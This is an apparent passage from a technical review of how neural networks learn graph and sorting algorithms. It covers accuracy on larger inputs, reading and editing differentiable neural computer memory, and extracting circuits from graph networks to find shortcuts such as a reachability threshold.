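| Same network without hints | 94.81% | no |
| Mohsenvand, one network per task | 97.04% | no |
| One network for all tasks | 97.20% | no |

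Yu and colleagues found that removing hints improved performance on most tasks, and that networks trained without them generally did better on inputs of up to 256 items. Minder and colleagues had already found no consistent benefit from hints in 2023. Plausibly, this is because hints force the network to imitate every step of a particular algorithm, when it might have found steps that suit its architecture better. But removing hints makes the network harder to interpret, since an examiner can no longer assume that its states correspond to those of the textbook algorithm.

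These averages are mostly node-level scores at 64 items, so they overstate how often the network gets a whole graph right. If errors are independent, an accuracy of 97% on a single task would mean that only about one graph in seven is entirely right. The averages also combine tasks that the network has mastered with tasks that it has not, such as depth-first search, on which Mohsenvand's single-task networks average 73%. A version that uses numbers only in comparisons is right on every test input for 9 of the 12 tasks that require only comparisons. Choosing the better version for each task gives an average of 97.98%, but Mohsenvand made some of the choices after seeing results. With the originally registered choices, the average is 94.77%.

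Depth also remains a problem. On graphs with 256 nodes and answers up to 244 steps deep, Mohsenvand's standard network, trained on eleven of the tasks together, got 77.3% of the Bellman-Ford pointers right. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when a second network of the same kind was added alongside it, and to 94.2% when the comparison-based version was added instead. A further change to that version raised accuracy to 98.2%.

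Schutz and colleagues report the share of problems solved completely, and the older methods look weaker by this measure. At 64 nodes, a standard graph network trained with hints solved 12.4% of Bellman-Ford problems and 2.6% of those for Prim's algorithm, which builds a spanning tree. Their system, GNARL, treats an algorithm as a series of choices. The network picks a node or an edge, and ordinary program code carries out the update. It learns by imitating the choices of the real algorithm, which is similar to training on hints. GNARL solved every breadth-first and depth-first search problem, 93.6% of those for Bellman-Ford and 59.0% of those for Prim.

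The last two figures are the share of problems in which GNARL reached a correct state within a step limit. For these algorithms, a run ends as soon as the solution is correct or the limit is reached, so the network does not have to recognise that it has finished. This helps considerably with Bellman-Ford, because the program code does the arithmetic and updating the edges in almost any order eventually gives the right distances. The network has to learn an order that reaches them before the limit.

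Some networks score perfectly on large inputs, but so far they tend to rely on a lot of built-in knowledge. The discrete network of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova gets every graph right at 1,600 nodes after training on hints. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) applies the same idea to insertion sort, which moves each item left until it is in place. After training on sequences of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test sequence of 64 and 128 correctly. Each pair of neighbours came with a bit that says which is larger, so the network did not learn to compare numbers. It also trained on every intermediate state of the algorithm and on an extra signal marking the end of each inner loop. Without that signal it sorted no sequences, even at length 16, although the information was available to it.

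So a 100% score can mean different things. Mylonas and Spyropoulos have shown that gradient descent can fit the rules of insertion sort exactly when the designer supplies the states, the comparisons and the loop signal. Their result is weaker evidence that a network would find such rules by itself than Mohsenvand's result on finding the largest item. Mohsenvand's network trained on answers alone, and its accuracy was still 99.95% or higher when the sets had a thousand times as many items as the largest it had trained on, although exact comparison was also part of its design.

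### What a pass proves

Passing this test shows that the learned procedure works on problems up to the largest size tested, but it may still fail on slightly larger ones. Mohsenvand trained networks on 2-SAT, which asks whether a list of two-variable conditions can all hold at once. If they cannot, the contradiction appears at the end of a chain of implications. The training problems had chains of at most 16 implications. One network, which had more steps than it needed during training, learned a rule that works only for chains of up to about 24 to 31. A test on chains of 20 would not have distinguished it from the networks trained with a tighter limit on steps. Those networks went on to solve problems with chains of 256 to 511 implications, with a single error in three runs.

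Passing a test on larger problems also doesn't show which procedure the network learned. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS-30 baseline on insertion sort, with hints, and then applied its output decoder after every step instead of only at the end. For half of the 64 test sequences, each 16 numbers long, the decoded output was already sorted after step 4, whereas real insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The network also predicted the hints badly throughout, so it was evidently taking some shortcut to the sorted order, though the experiment does not show which. Every correct sorting method produces the same output, so checking only the final outputs could not have exposed the shortcut at any sequence length.

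## Step two: read the memory while the network works

The next step is to watch the network's intermediate work. This is easy to set up with an explicit memory, because the architecture computes how strongly the controller writes to and reads from each cell at every step. An examiner only has to log these numbers.

### Drawing the read weights on the graph

Shamshoum and colleagues describe the procedure for a DNC that looks for a shortest path. As each edge of the graph arrives, the examiner notes which cell has the largest write weight, building an index from cells to edges. During the silent planning steps, the examiner logs the read weights and shades each edge by the weight on its cell. The pictures show which edges the network read, and in what order.

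The index records where the network wrote when an edge arrived, but not what it wrote. To check the contents, Graves and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 40,000 vectors that a DNC had written to memory, each labelled with the edge that was arriving at the time. They also applied the classifier to the lookup keys, which shows what the controller was searching for as well as what it retrieved. A DNC usually has several read heads. Each head performs one read per step and has a setting that shows whether it is looking up content or following the order in which memory was written.

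A trace for the four-place map might look like this, with numbers invented for illustration. The edges arrive in the order b to t, s to a, a to b and s to b, followed by the query from s to t. The DNC measures path length in edges, so the right answer is s, b, t.

| Cell | Arriving when written | Step 1, head 1 | Step 1, head 2 | Step 2, head 1 | Step 2, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b to t | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
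| 2 | s to a | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | a to b | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4 | s to b | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 5 | query | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In step 1, head 1 divides its weight between the two edges that leave s, and head 2 reads the only edge that enters t. In step 2, the heads settle on two edges that meet at b. On the map, this looks like a search that starts from both ends and stops when the two sides connect.

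### What DNC traces have shown

The clearest published trace comes from a task that needs no search. Graves and colleagues gave a DNC part of the London Underground map, a starting station and a list of lines to take, and it had to name the stations along the way. Their example starts at Victoria and has seven stops. The DNC wrote each edge of the map to its own cell and the seven instructions to other cells. While it answered, one head moved through the instructions in the order they were written, and the other looked up the edge for the current station and line. At the last stop, the second head's key decoded as an eastbound Central line edge with no destination, and the cell it retrieved held the complete edge, which ends at Tottenham Court Road.

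That is unusually readable for a neural network, and there is also some independent evidence that each edge has its own cell. Graves and colleagues varied the memory size and graph size for a DNC trained on this task, and found that it needed more cells for graphs with more edges.

There is much less evidence for search. For shortest paths, Graves and colleagues say that a visualization "suggests" that the DNC explored the links leading out from the start and end stations until it found a connection. They support this with a video but give no count of how often it happens. Searching from both ends would make sense with only ten planning steps, because each side has to cover only half the route. But the DNC found a shortest route for only 55.3% of the four-step journeys on the Underground map. It would be useful to know whether the traces look different when it fails. Wayne and Graves (2016)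 also describe the method, in their announcement post *Differentiable neural computers*, as visualizing which locations the controller reads to produce which answers.

Graves and colleagues took measurements in their block puzzle experiment. The board has three columns and up to six numbered blocks, and the DNC sees it at every step. The network first receives up to ten goals, each a set of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and cannot move any blocks yet. It then receives a cue for one of the goals and starts to move blocks. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, using rewards rather than examples of correct moves.

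For 800 episodes, Graves and colleagues found the cells that the network read when the cue named the goal to pursue. They took the contents of those cells at the network's last write to them, up to about 60 steps before the first move, and averaged them into one vector per episode. A logistic regression on these vectors predicted the first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for a prediction based only on how common each move is. Graves and colleagues conclude that the DNC had written its decision to memory before acting on it, and so had learned to make a plan. If they are right, the network must have worked out a first move for each goal as it came in, before the cue named one, although the task did not require this.

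The comparison with 17% is weak, though. The right first move depends on the board and the goal, and the network was receiving both while it wrote. If a cell stored only the conditions and the board, a classifier might still predict the move fairly well from it, without any decision in memory. Logistic regression can only add up weighted inputs, which limits how much of the problem it could solve by itself, but some first moves may be easy to guess. Training the same classifier on the raw board and conditions, as Bush and colleagues did with their probes, would show how much of the 89% requires planning by the network. The 89% also covers only the first move, not the later moves in a plan.

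### Episodic Planning Networks

Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, built a network that has to fill its memory by exploring. Their Episodic Planning Network (EPN) stores one cell per step of experience, containing the previous observation, the action taken and the next observation. Each cell is therefore an edge of the map, much as in the DNC. To choose an action, the EPN attaches the current goal to every cell, then applies the same attention layer several times to exchange information among all the cells. It receives its current position only after the last round, so the earlier rounds can compute something about the goal and the map but not about the route from that position.

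Ritter and colleagues trained EPNs on street images from neighbourhoods with five intersections in 12 European cities and regions, then tested them in a part of Paris not used in training. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and whenever the agent reached its goal, it got a new one in the same neighbourhood. The EPN reached 28.7 goals per episode. Earlier agents with a similar memory but no repeated attention reached at most 14.5, and an LSTM without such a memory reached 10.0. In the last third of each episode, when exploration was mostly over, the EPN did 88% as well as an oracle that knows the map and always takes the shortest path. It did almost as well relative to the oracle in neighbourhoods with seven and nine intersections.

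To find out what the rounds compute, Ritter and colleagues froze a trained EPN and replaced its final part with a decoder trained to output the distance between a random place and a random goal. They trained a separate decoder on the state after each of rounds 1 to 6. Decoders for later rounds were accurate for places farther from the goal. This continued in rounds 5 and 6, although the EPN had trained with only four rounds. In one neighbourhood with 12 intersections, they saw the region of accurate distances spread outwards from the goal.

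They compare this with value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that repeatedly updates each place's value from its neighbours' values. When every step has the same length, value iteration works like Bellman-Ford run backwards from the goal. On the four-place map, with distance measured in edges, the first round would give b a distance of 1, and the second would give a and s a distance of 2.

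The decoders were all the same size, so their growing reach must come from the rounds. This is good evidence that information spreads from the goal through the stored map, but weaker evidence for value iteration in particular. A network that joined short routes into longer ones, like FloydNet, would also reach farther with each round, though its reach could double each time instead of growing by one step. Ritter and colleagues call the algorithm "value iteration-like", which seems about right.

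They also showed that the repeated rounds matter for behaviour. Planners with only one round did worse, and the advantage of four rounds over two grew on larger maps. But they did not change the contents of individual cells. The results of doing so after the first round would be hard to interpret, because by then every cell has received information from all the others and no longer represents a single edge.

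### When a read covers many cells

A trace is easy to read if each head puts nearly all its weight on one cell. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) identifies three reasons why DNC heads often fail to do this.

One problem is that content lookup compares the key with the whole cell, including the part that the controller does not know yet. Suppose that a memory has 16 cells with 16 entries each, and that the controller marks one cell by setting its first entry to 1, while the other cells have 0 there. The remaining 15 entries of every cell hold data and are all 1 or −1. A key that contains only the mark then has a cosine similarity of just $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ with the right cell and 0 with the rest. With a strength $\beta$ of 8, the right cell gets a read weight of

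$$\frac{e^{8 \times 0.25}}{e^{8 \times 0.25} + 15} \approx 0.33.$$

If the controller could mask the data and compare only the marks, the similarity would be 1 and the weight would be above 0.99. Csordás and Schmidhuber added such a mask.

The DNC also frees cells without erasing them, so a lookup can find an old entry as easily as its replacement. A trace then shows two peaks, one of them on a cell the network has already freed. Wiping cells when the network frees them fixes this. The third problem is that the links that record the order of writing pick up noise with every write, and the noise compounds when a head follows several links in a row. If each jump keeps 90% of the weight on the right cell, only about 35% is left after ten jumps. Csordás and Schmidhuber saw these weights blur over time and found that the network mostly stopped using the links and used content lookup instead. When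 they let the controller sharpen the link weights, the network used the links again.

An examiner can detect blur by computing $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is roughly the number of cells a read covers. This value is about 1.1 for head 2 in step 1 of the table, and about 7 for the unmasked lookup above. A value of 2 may be harmless, as when head 1 reads both edges that leave s, but the examiner cannot assume that the controller can separate the two edges from the average it receives.

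Masking and wiping also cut the DNC's mean error on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple questions about short stories, from 16.9% to 9.5%. However, they have to be in place during training, so they can't make a network that was trained without them easier to read. They also leave the memory's contents hard to understand. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspected that the standard DNC copied repeated sequences by using a different key for each repetition, but found this hard to prove because people can't easily interpret the keys or the stored vectors.

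A more drastic remedy is to allow only one cell per read. *Learning Algorithmic Solutions to Symbolic Planning Tasks with a Neural Computer Architecture* (Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters, 2019) does this in a network based on the DNC. Choosing a single cell is not a smooth operation, so the network was trained with an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, it learned to build a search tree of board positions and to backtrack. After training on problems of up to 15 steps, it solved one that took 330,631 steps. But separate modules carried out the moves and checked whether the board matched the goal, so the network learned to direct a search whose parts the designers had chosen.

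### When the controller does not need the memory

A sharp trace can still be irrelevant to the answer. In a DNC, the output $y$ is a sum of two contributions, one from the controller's state $h$ and one from what the heads have just read, $r$:

$$y = W_h h + W_r r + b$$

During training, the network may learn to rely only on the first term. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, tested for this by computing answers from the memory's contribution alone and comparing them with the normal answers. Networks in which memory contributed strongly tended to do well. In training runs that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on whether the answer was correct. These networks differed only in their random starting weights, so an examiner should test each network rather than rely on a result from another run.

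To discourage the bypass, Franke and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off parts of the controller's direct contribution during training. For a DNC that used only content lookup, this reduced the mean error on bAbI from 17.6% to 9.7%. Adding a method that keeps the internal signals in a stable range lowered the error to 6.3%. The traces also became easier to understand. The network stopped writing uninformative words such as articles to memory, and the memory had most influence when an answer was due. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) uses the same kind of dropout to encourage memory use in a simplified DNC meant to be explainable.

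Franke and colleagues' test can give a wrong picture of how much the memory matters, because it covers only the direct path to the output. What the heads read also goes back into the controller at the next step, so the controller's own contribution to the output may depend on the memory. A stricter test would replace everything the heads read, at every step, with what they read in an unrelated run.

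Stacks have a similar problem, even though they seem to leave little doubt about what the network is doing. In a stack, the network can only add items at the top (push) and remove them from the top (pop). *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* (Hao, Merrill and colleagues, 2018) compared controllers with and without their own hidden state. The table shows median percentage accuracy over ten runs on test data that was longer or more deeply nested than the training data.

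| Task | Stack, no hidden state | Stack and LSTM | LSTM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 100.0 | 71.0 | 68.6 |
| Predict closing brackets | 80.3 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| Evaluate logical formulas | 91.2 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| Choose "has" or "have" | 68.8 | 88.8 | 88.2 |

On string reversal, the controller without a hidden state used the stack as a programmer would, pushing every symbol and then popping them all. LSTM controllers, which could also store the string in their hidden state, pushed and popped in much the same way in every phase of the task. Adding a stack hardly changed their accuracy on any of the four tasks. Even controllers without a hidden state did not always use the stack as intended. When they predicted closing brackets, they never popped, and apparently used the top of the stack as working memory. Hao and colleagues point out that few training examples require full use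 of a stack, so training does little to favor the general solution.

An examiner can check for this by comparing the network with the same controller trained without the memory. If both do equally well, the examiner can probably learn little from the trace about how the network gets its answers. The examiner can also choose a controller without a hidden state, which has to keep its intermediate results in the memory, but the table shows that this often lowers accuracy.

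### Cells that hold more than one edge

The index from cells to edges is also reliable only if the network stores one edge per cell. Shamshoum and colleagues note that a DNC might instead store a node together with its neighbours in a single cell and retrieve them all in one read. On the four-place map, the edge from b to t arrives first and the edge from s to b arrives last. A controller that still holds the first edge could write "s to b, and b leads to t" to cell 4. One read of that cell would return the whole route, but the examiner's picture would show only the edge from s to b, so the network would seem to have stopped its search halfway.

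One sign that cells hold several edges each is that the network still works when the graph has more edges than the memory has cells. The DNCs of Shamshoum and colleagues lost accuracy at about that point, which suggests that most of their cells held one edge each. Their network with $n^2$ planning steps is a better candidate for storing several edges per cell, because it finished after a nearly constant number of steps. An examiner can check a cell directly by training decoders to recover every edge of the graph from it, including edges that arrived earlier. The decoder of Graves and colleagues was trained to recover only the arriving edge, so it could not have revealed others.

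### Edit a cell to find out why the network read it

Even a sharp, correctly decoded trace shows only which memory locations the network read. The trace in the first table fits a search from both ends, but it also fits a controller that computed the route in its hidden state as the edges arrived, then read the two edges only to prepare its output. Logging more traces of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

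*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* makes the same point with a 2021 experiment on two agents. One had internal memory, and the other used its position in the room to keep track of its task. Recordings of normal runs could not show whether an agent was using internal memory. Changing the situation revealed the difference, because only an agent with internal memory could return to the correct wall afterwards.

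To test the DNC, an examiner would overwrite a memory cell after the network receives the last edge and before the first planning step. For example, the examiner could replace the contents of cell 3, which holds the edge from a to b, with the vector that the same network wrote for a direct edge from s to t in another run. If the network searches its memory, head 1 should now read cell 3, and the answer should change from s, b, t to s, t. If the route is already in the hidden state, the answer should stay the same. As a control, the examiner can replace the cell's contents with another run's vector for a to b, which should change nothing. Repeating the edit after the planning steps would show whether the route is fixed by then or still depends on what the network reads from memory as it answers.

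Setting the cell to zero would be simpler, but it could spoil the result by creating a state that never occurs in normal use. The examiner would also have to add the edge from s to t to the permitted moves, because Graves and colleagues restricted the DNC's answers to edges that really leave the current node. Without this change, the network could not give the new answer even if it had found it.

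A similar swap would test the claim about the block puzzle. The examiner could replace the cells for a goal with those the network wrote for the same goal on a different board, where the right first move is different. The network should then make the right move for the other board if the cells contain a decision, or for the current board if they contain only the conditions.

*Causal Memory Policy* (2026), which treats changes to a language model's memory as interventions, stresses that a stored item affects the answer only if the model retrieves it. So when editing a cell has no effect, that result is informative only together with the read weights, which show whether the network read the cell.

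Editing a memory's contents can show that the obvious interpretation of its role is wrong. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examines models that reason about images with the help of extra slots for internal vectors. The slots looked like a visual memory, but replacing their contents with zeros, random noise or a fixed vector changed accuracy by at most 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the markers at the boundaries of the slots affected the same models strongly.

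Graves, Shamshoum, Ritter, Hao, Franke, Csordás and their colleagues all read an explicit memory or measured its influence, but none of these six studies overwrites a chosen cell during search or planning to see whether the answer changes as predicted. This decisive test would require only a trained network and permission to write to its memory. *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms* (2019) criticised earlier work for guessing at strategies from pictures of single cases without verifying them. It proposed a way to analyse memory cells and verify such guesses, but applied it to reversing sequences and evaluating arithmetic, neither of which requires search.

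## Step three: find the mechanism inside a graph network

Editing a memory cell can show that a network depends on the cell's contents, but not how the network computed them. In a graph network, the message and update functions compute them. These functions are small, and every node uses the same ones, so a researcher can try to analyze them weight by weight and produce one description that covers every node of every graph.

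He et al. start with a trained network and look for the circuit inside it that produces the answers. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, start with the algorithm. They calculate weights that make a network run it exactly, then check how closely trained networks resemble the result. The first method measures how faithfully a circuit reproduces the network, and the second measures how closely the network matches the algorithm. A circuit can reproduce a network perfectly even if the network runs the wrong algorithm, and a network can give right answers using very different steps from the textbook algorithm.

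### How to find a circuit

In the diagram that He and colleagues search, every weight is a connection, and each neuron appears only once, no matter how many nodes the input graph has.

The search begins with a corrupted copy of each input. For shortest paths, the source normally starts with the value 0 and all other nodes with 1,000, meaning that no route is known yet. The corrupted copy swaps these values and sets every road length to zero. On the four-place map, s would start at 1,000 and a, b and t at 0. The nodes and edges stay the same, so every activation in the corrupted run has a counterpart in the clean run.

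Next, each connection gets a score for how much it matters. Removing them one at a time would take a separate run for each of the 18,240 connections. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every removal from two forward runs and one backward pass. The score of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

$$\left|\,(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\,\right|$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the activations of neuron $i$ in the clean and corrupted runs, and $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs. A connection scores highly if the corruption changes the sending neuron a lot and the output is sensitive to the receiving neuron. A gradient is only accurate for small changes, and this corruption is a large one, so a more careful version averages the gradient over 20 inputs between the corrupted one and the clean one.

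The method averages the scores over all nodes and test graphs before it takes the absolute value. A connection that raises the loss at some nodes and lowers it at others could therefore score near zero, even though it matters at both.

He et al. build the circuit from complete paths, because a circuit made of only the highest-scoring connections might contain dead ends. They take the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit, find the highest-scoring path from input to output that passes through it, and add the whole path, repeating until the circuit is large enough. Then they run the circuit alone to test whether it is sufficient, and the network without the circuit to test whether it is necessary.

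### Ten connections that run Bellman-Ford

The first network He and colleagues examined has two layers, each of which takes a minimum over neighbours, so it can run two rounds of Bellman-Ford. After two rounds on the four-place map, the right output for t is 5, not the final distance of 4. The design and training method come from *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The network trains on a few graphs with at most six nodes, with a penalty on the total size of its weights that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. He and colleagues tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes and found a circuit that uses 10 of its 18,240 connections.

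| What runs | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 0.0545 |
| Network without the circuit | about 21,871 |

The test loss sums the relative errors of the nodes within two steps of the source, then averages over graphs. The last figure shows that the network no longer works, but its exact size means little. The relative error divides by the network's answer, so it becomes enormous when that answer is close to zero. The circuit alone does slightly better than the full network, so the other 18,230 connections seem to add only a little noise.

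Ten is also the smallest possible number of connections for two rounds, as Nerem and colleagues had worked out in advance. Each round needs five. Two bring in the neighbour's distance and the length of the road, one passes their sum on to the minimum, and two carry the result through the update function. The network can store distances at a different scale from the real ones, as long as the second round corrects for this. For example, if the first round doubles everything, a holds 2 and b holds 8. The second round then halves the stored values before it adds the road lengths. For b, it compares 8/2 = 4 with 2/2 + 2 = 3 and keeps 3, and t gets 8/2 + 1 = 5. Nerem and colleagues saw their trained weights settle into this kind of pattern.

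This network has high circuit fidelity and high algorithm match. But the researchers knew which algorithm to expect and how many connections it needs, so the experiment validates the method more than it reveals anything about the network.

A variant of the experiment had a less predictable result. In the main version, every node has a road of length zero to itself, so the minimum automatically compares a node's old value with the new candidates. When He and colleagues left these roads out, the update function had to learn the comparison. The circuit they found has 17 connections and computes the minimum of the best new candidate $x$ and the old value $y$ as

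$$\min(x, y) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If x is 5 and y is 4, the result is 5 − 1 = 4, and if x is 3, it is 3 − 0 = 3. The learned version is slightly off. It weights x by 0.5905 and y by 0.6102, so the correction only starts when x is more than about 3.3% larger than y. If a new route is 2% longer than the old one, this part of the network lets the longer value through. Such a small error would hardly show up in the test loss, but anyone who has the circuit can calculate when it happens.

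The ten-connection circuit took some time to appear. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the main network already worked well on large graphs, but the circuit that He and colleagues extracted at that point had 73 connections. It had 31 after 2,000 rounds and 10 by 3,000. The mechanism needed the extra connections at first, so they were not leftovers from memorising the training data. Stopping training as soon as the network passed its tests would have produced a network that behaves the same but is much harder to read. Training from four other random starts produced circuits that work the same way but use different neurons.

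He et al. compared four ways of scoring connections, and three found the ten-connection circuit. One of the three simply ranks connections by the size of their weights. The circuit is easy to find in a network this sparse, mostly because of the penalty used during training.

### The reachability shortcut

The same method exposed a shortcut that no test had revealed. He and colleagues trained a second network to compute two-round shortest distances and, at the same time, decide which nodes breadth-first search would reach from the source in two steps. For the second task, each node also received a flag, 1 for the source and 0 for all others. Breadth-first search would spread this flag from neighbour to neighbour.

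The network classified every node in the test set correctly. But its circuit has 11 of 18,432 connections and is almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The additional connection leads from a neuron that holds the shortest distance to the reachability output, which is

$$\text{output} = -0.2927\,z + 2.6463$$

where $z$ is the activation of that neuron. A positive output means "reachable". The sign changes at $z = 2.6463/0.2927 \approx 9.04$. With an activation of 3, the output is about 1.77, so the node counts as reachable. A node without a known route still carries a value derived from the initial 1,000, which makes the output strongly negative. The circuit does not spread the flag at all. It checks whether the distance is small.

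Reading reachability from distance is reasonable, and a programmer might do the same by checking whether the distance is still infinite, but the network's threshold is in the wrong place. Any threshold between the longest real distance and the marker for "no route" separates the two groups, and nothing in training favored a high one. The equation therefore predicts failures on maps with long roads. If all roads on the four-place map were ten times longer, b would have a distance of 30 after two rounds. If the neuron's own units are close to the real ones, the output would be about −6.1, and the network would classify b as unreachable although a road leads there directly from s.

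The circuit does not account for everything the full network does. On its own, the circuit classifies 98.31% of nodes correctly, compared with 100% for the full network. Without the circuit, the network's accuracy drops to 81.98%, the same as calling every node reachable. The circuit covers about nine-tenths of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Some other part of the network must correct the remaining errors, and it might make failures on long roads less common than the equation suggests.

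This circuit has fairly high fidelity to the network but low algorithm match with breadth-first search. The test graphs were much larger than the training graphs, but the tests needed to vary road lengths rather than size, which a tester would know from reading the equation.

### Seven tasks in one network

He and colleagues also applied the method to a network that is closer to current practice. It uses the same two-layer core, with 99,712 connections, for seven tasks from CLRS-30, and has separate input and output layers for each task. The network was trained on graphs with 4 to 16 nodes, and the table shows its accuracy on new graphs with 16 and 80 nodes.

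| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | 70.73% | 36.42% |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Prim's spanning tree | 81.15% | 48.18% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Articulation points | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | 78.68% | 88.22% |

An articulation point is a node whose removal would split the graph, and a bridge is an edge with the same property.

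The method still found small parts of the core that reproduce much of the network's behaviour, but on depth-first search that behaviour is wrong for most nodes in the larger graphs. A faithful circuit for this task explains a procedure that does not work, so its fidelity is no evidence that the network learned the algorithm. These circuits also contain hundreds of connections, and He and colleagues did not turn any of them into a formula like the one for reachability.

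They compared circuits that each made up less than 1% of the core. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlap strongly, as do those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. This fits the textbook versions, because the first three algorithms all use edge lengths, and the usual methods for finding articulation points and bridges are built on depth-first search. They suggest that shared circuits may explain why training on related tasks together can help. Veličković and colleagues had found, for example, that networks learn shortest paths much better when they learn reachability at the same time.

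However, the overlap may have a simpler cause. Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford are the only tasks with edge lengths in the input, and the corrupted inputs for all three remove those lengths. Their circuits could overlap because they share the connections that process edge lengths, even if the network uses the result quite differently in each task.

### Compare trained weights with compiled ones

Saldyt and Kambhampati's method, neural compilation, turns an algorithm into the weights of a graph network without any training, much as a compiler turns source code into processor instructions. For Bellman-Ford, each node's state holds four numbers: its distance from the source, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor on the best route, and its own identifier. The network is a graph attention network, which gives each neighbour an attention weight, much as a DNC gives each memory row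 a read weight. The compiled weights make each node select the neighbour that offers the smallest total distance. If no neighbour has been reached yet, the node selects itself and keeps its state. A network with 500 parameters is large enough for this.

Researchers can compare a trained network's internal workings, as well as its answers, with those of the compiled network. They can check whether the trained network attends to the same neighbours at each step and whether its state contains the values the algorithm would hold then. These values form the algorithm's trace, also called its hints.

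Saldyt and Kambhampati trained at least 128 networks per algorithm and tested them on graphs larger than those in training.

| Training | Breadth-first search | Bellman-Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, average | 94.8% | 86.6% | 11.8% |
| Standard, best run | 99.7% | 92.2% | 21.0% |
| Without traces, average | 98.7% | 90.1% | 16.5% |

Depth-first search is not hard to fit. The networks got about 99% right on graphs of the sizes used in training and failed only on larger ones.

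A network trained on traces predicted them well only for the first few steps. Its attention resembled the compiled version only slightly at the beginning, and less later. This was true even of breadth-first search, where most final answers were right. Across training runs, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong link between a network's accuracy and how closely it matched the algorithm. Training also reduced the error on the final output much more than the error on the hints in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's insertion-sort baseline.

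A low match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the compiled weights are only one of many ways to run Bellman-Ford in a network. A trained network could track the same distances while spreading its attention differently. Saldyt and Kambhampati also point out that a network may hold the right values internally but fail to convert them into trace predictions.

The architecture may also prevent the network from following the textbook steps. In a standard graph attention network, the length of an edge affects how much weight a neighbour gets but not the content of its message, so the network has no obvious place to add up distances. When Saldyt and Kambhampati changed this, the average for Bellman-Ford rose from 86.6% to 90.7% and the spread between runs fell from 6.0 to 1.4 percentage points, though the best run hardly improved.

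To test whether training can find the exact solution in a very small network, Saldyt and Kambhampati trained 1,024 networks of the 500-parameter size on Bellman-Ford. Average accuracy was 39.0%, and the best run reached 59.1%. Changes to the architecture raised these figures to 74.4% and 88.8%. The compiled weights show that a perfect solution exists at this size, but no run found it. Further training from the compiled weights lowered average accuracy to just over 80%, though the outcome varied a lot with the order of the training examples.

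### Do networks learn parallel algorithms best?

Breadth-first and depth-first search visit the same nodes and differ mainly in the order. Saldyt and Kambhampati think this difference makes breadth-first search easy to learn and depth-first search hard. Breadth-first search can process all nodes in a layer at once, while depth-first search has to finish one branch before it can start the next. They hypothesize that gradient descent works best for algorithms in NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve together in a number of steps no larger than a power of the logarithm of the input size. Depth-first search with a fixed order of the nodes, as in CLRS-30, probably lies outside this class.

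They tested two other explanations. Depth-first search has longer traces, so they made breadth-first search expand one neighbour at a time to lengthen its traces, but its accuracy was still 92.9%. Depth-first traces are also more complicated, since they include visiting times and a stack. Accuracy on depth-first search stayed at 11.7% even when its traces held only the predecessors and visited nodes, as in breadth-first search.

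These controls have limits. Breadth-first search works better without traces, so a network may ignore the artificial sequence and process whole layers as before. A shorter trace doesn't make depth-first search simpler, because the network still has to store where to return after each dead end.

Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, tested the idea more directly. They trained the same networks on a sequential and a parallel algorithm for each of three tasks. With PGN, the network from the tests on larger graphs, the parallel version raised the score from 77.2% to 100% for searching a sorted list, from 50.9% to 62.0% for sorting, and from 35.1% to 82.3% for strongly connected components. The sorting result is uncertain because scores varied widely between the three training runs. The components result also fits the theory poorly, because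 by the paper's own measure of efficiency the parallel algorithm has no advantage in the worst case. That algorithm consists mostly of breadth-first searches, while the sequential one relies on depth-first search, so the improvement may reflect the same gap between the two kinds of search rather than provide independent evidence.

The gap has at least three rival explanations, two of which Saldyt and Kambhampati discuss as additional causes. One is the scalar bottleneck. An exact algorithm keeps each variable in a single number, whereas trained networks tend to spread information over many. The other is that many approximate solutions fit the training data, so gradient descent is likely to reach one of them before the rare exact one. Neither obviously explains why the two searches differ so much, although depth-first search has more to keep track of.

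The third explanation is a lack of suitable memory. In *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023) gave a graph network a stack for saving and later retrieving part of its state. The stack and a new way of sampling the training traces together significantly improved depth-first search on larger graphs. GNARL, which leaves the updates to program code, and the discrete network for insertion sort also handle sequential algorithms. Networks can therefore learn such algorithms with the right memory or enough built-in structure, so the hypothesis applies at best to standard networks with standard training.

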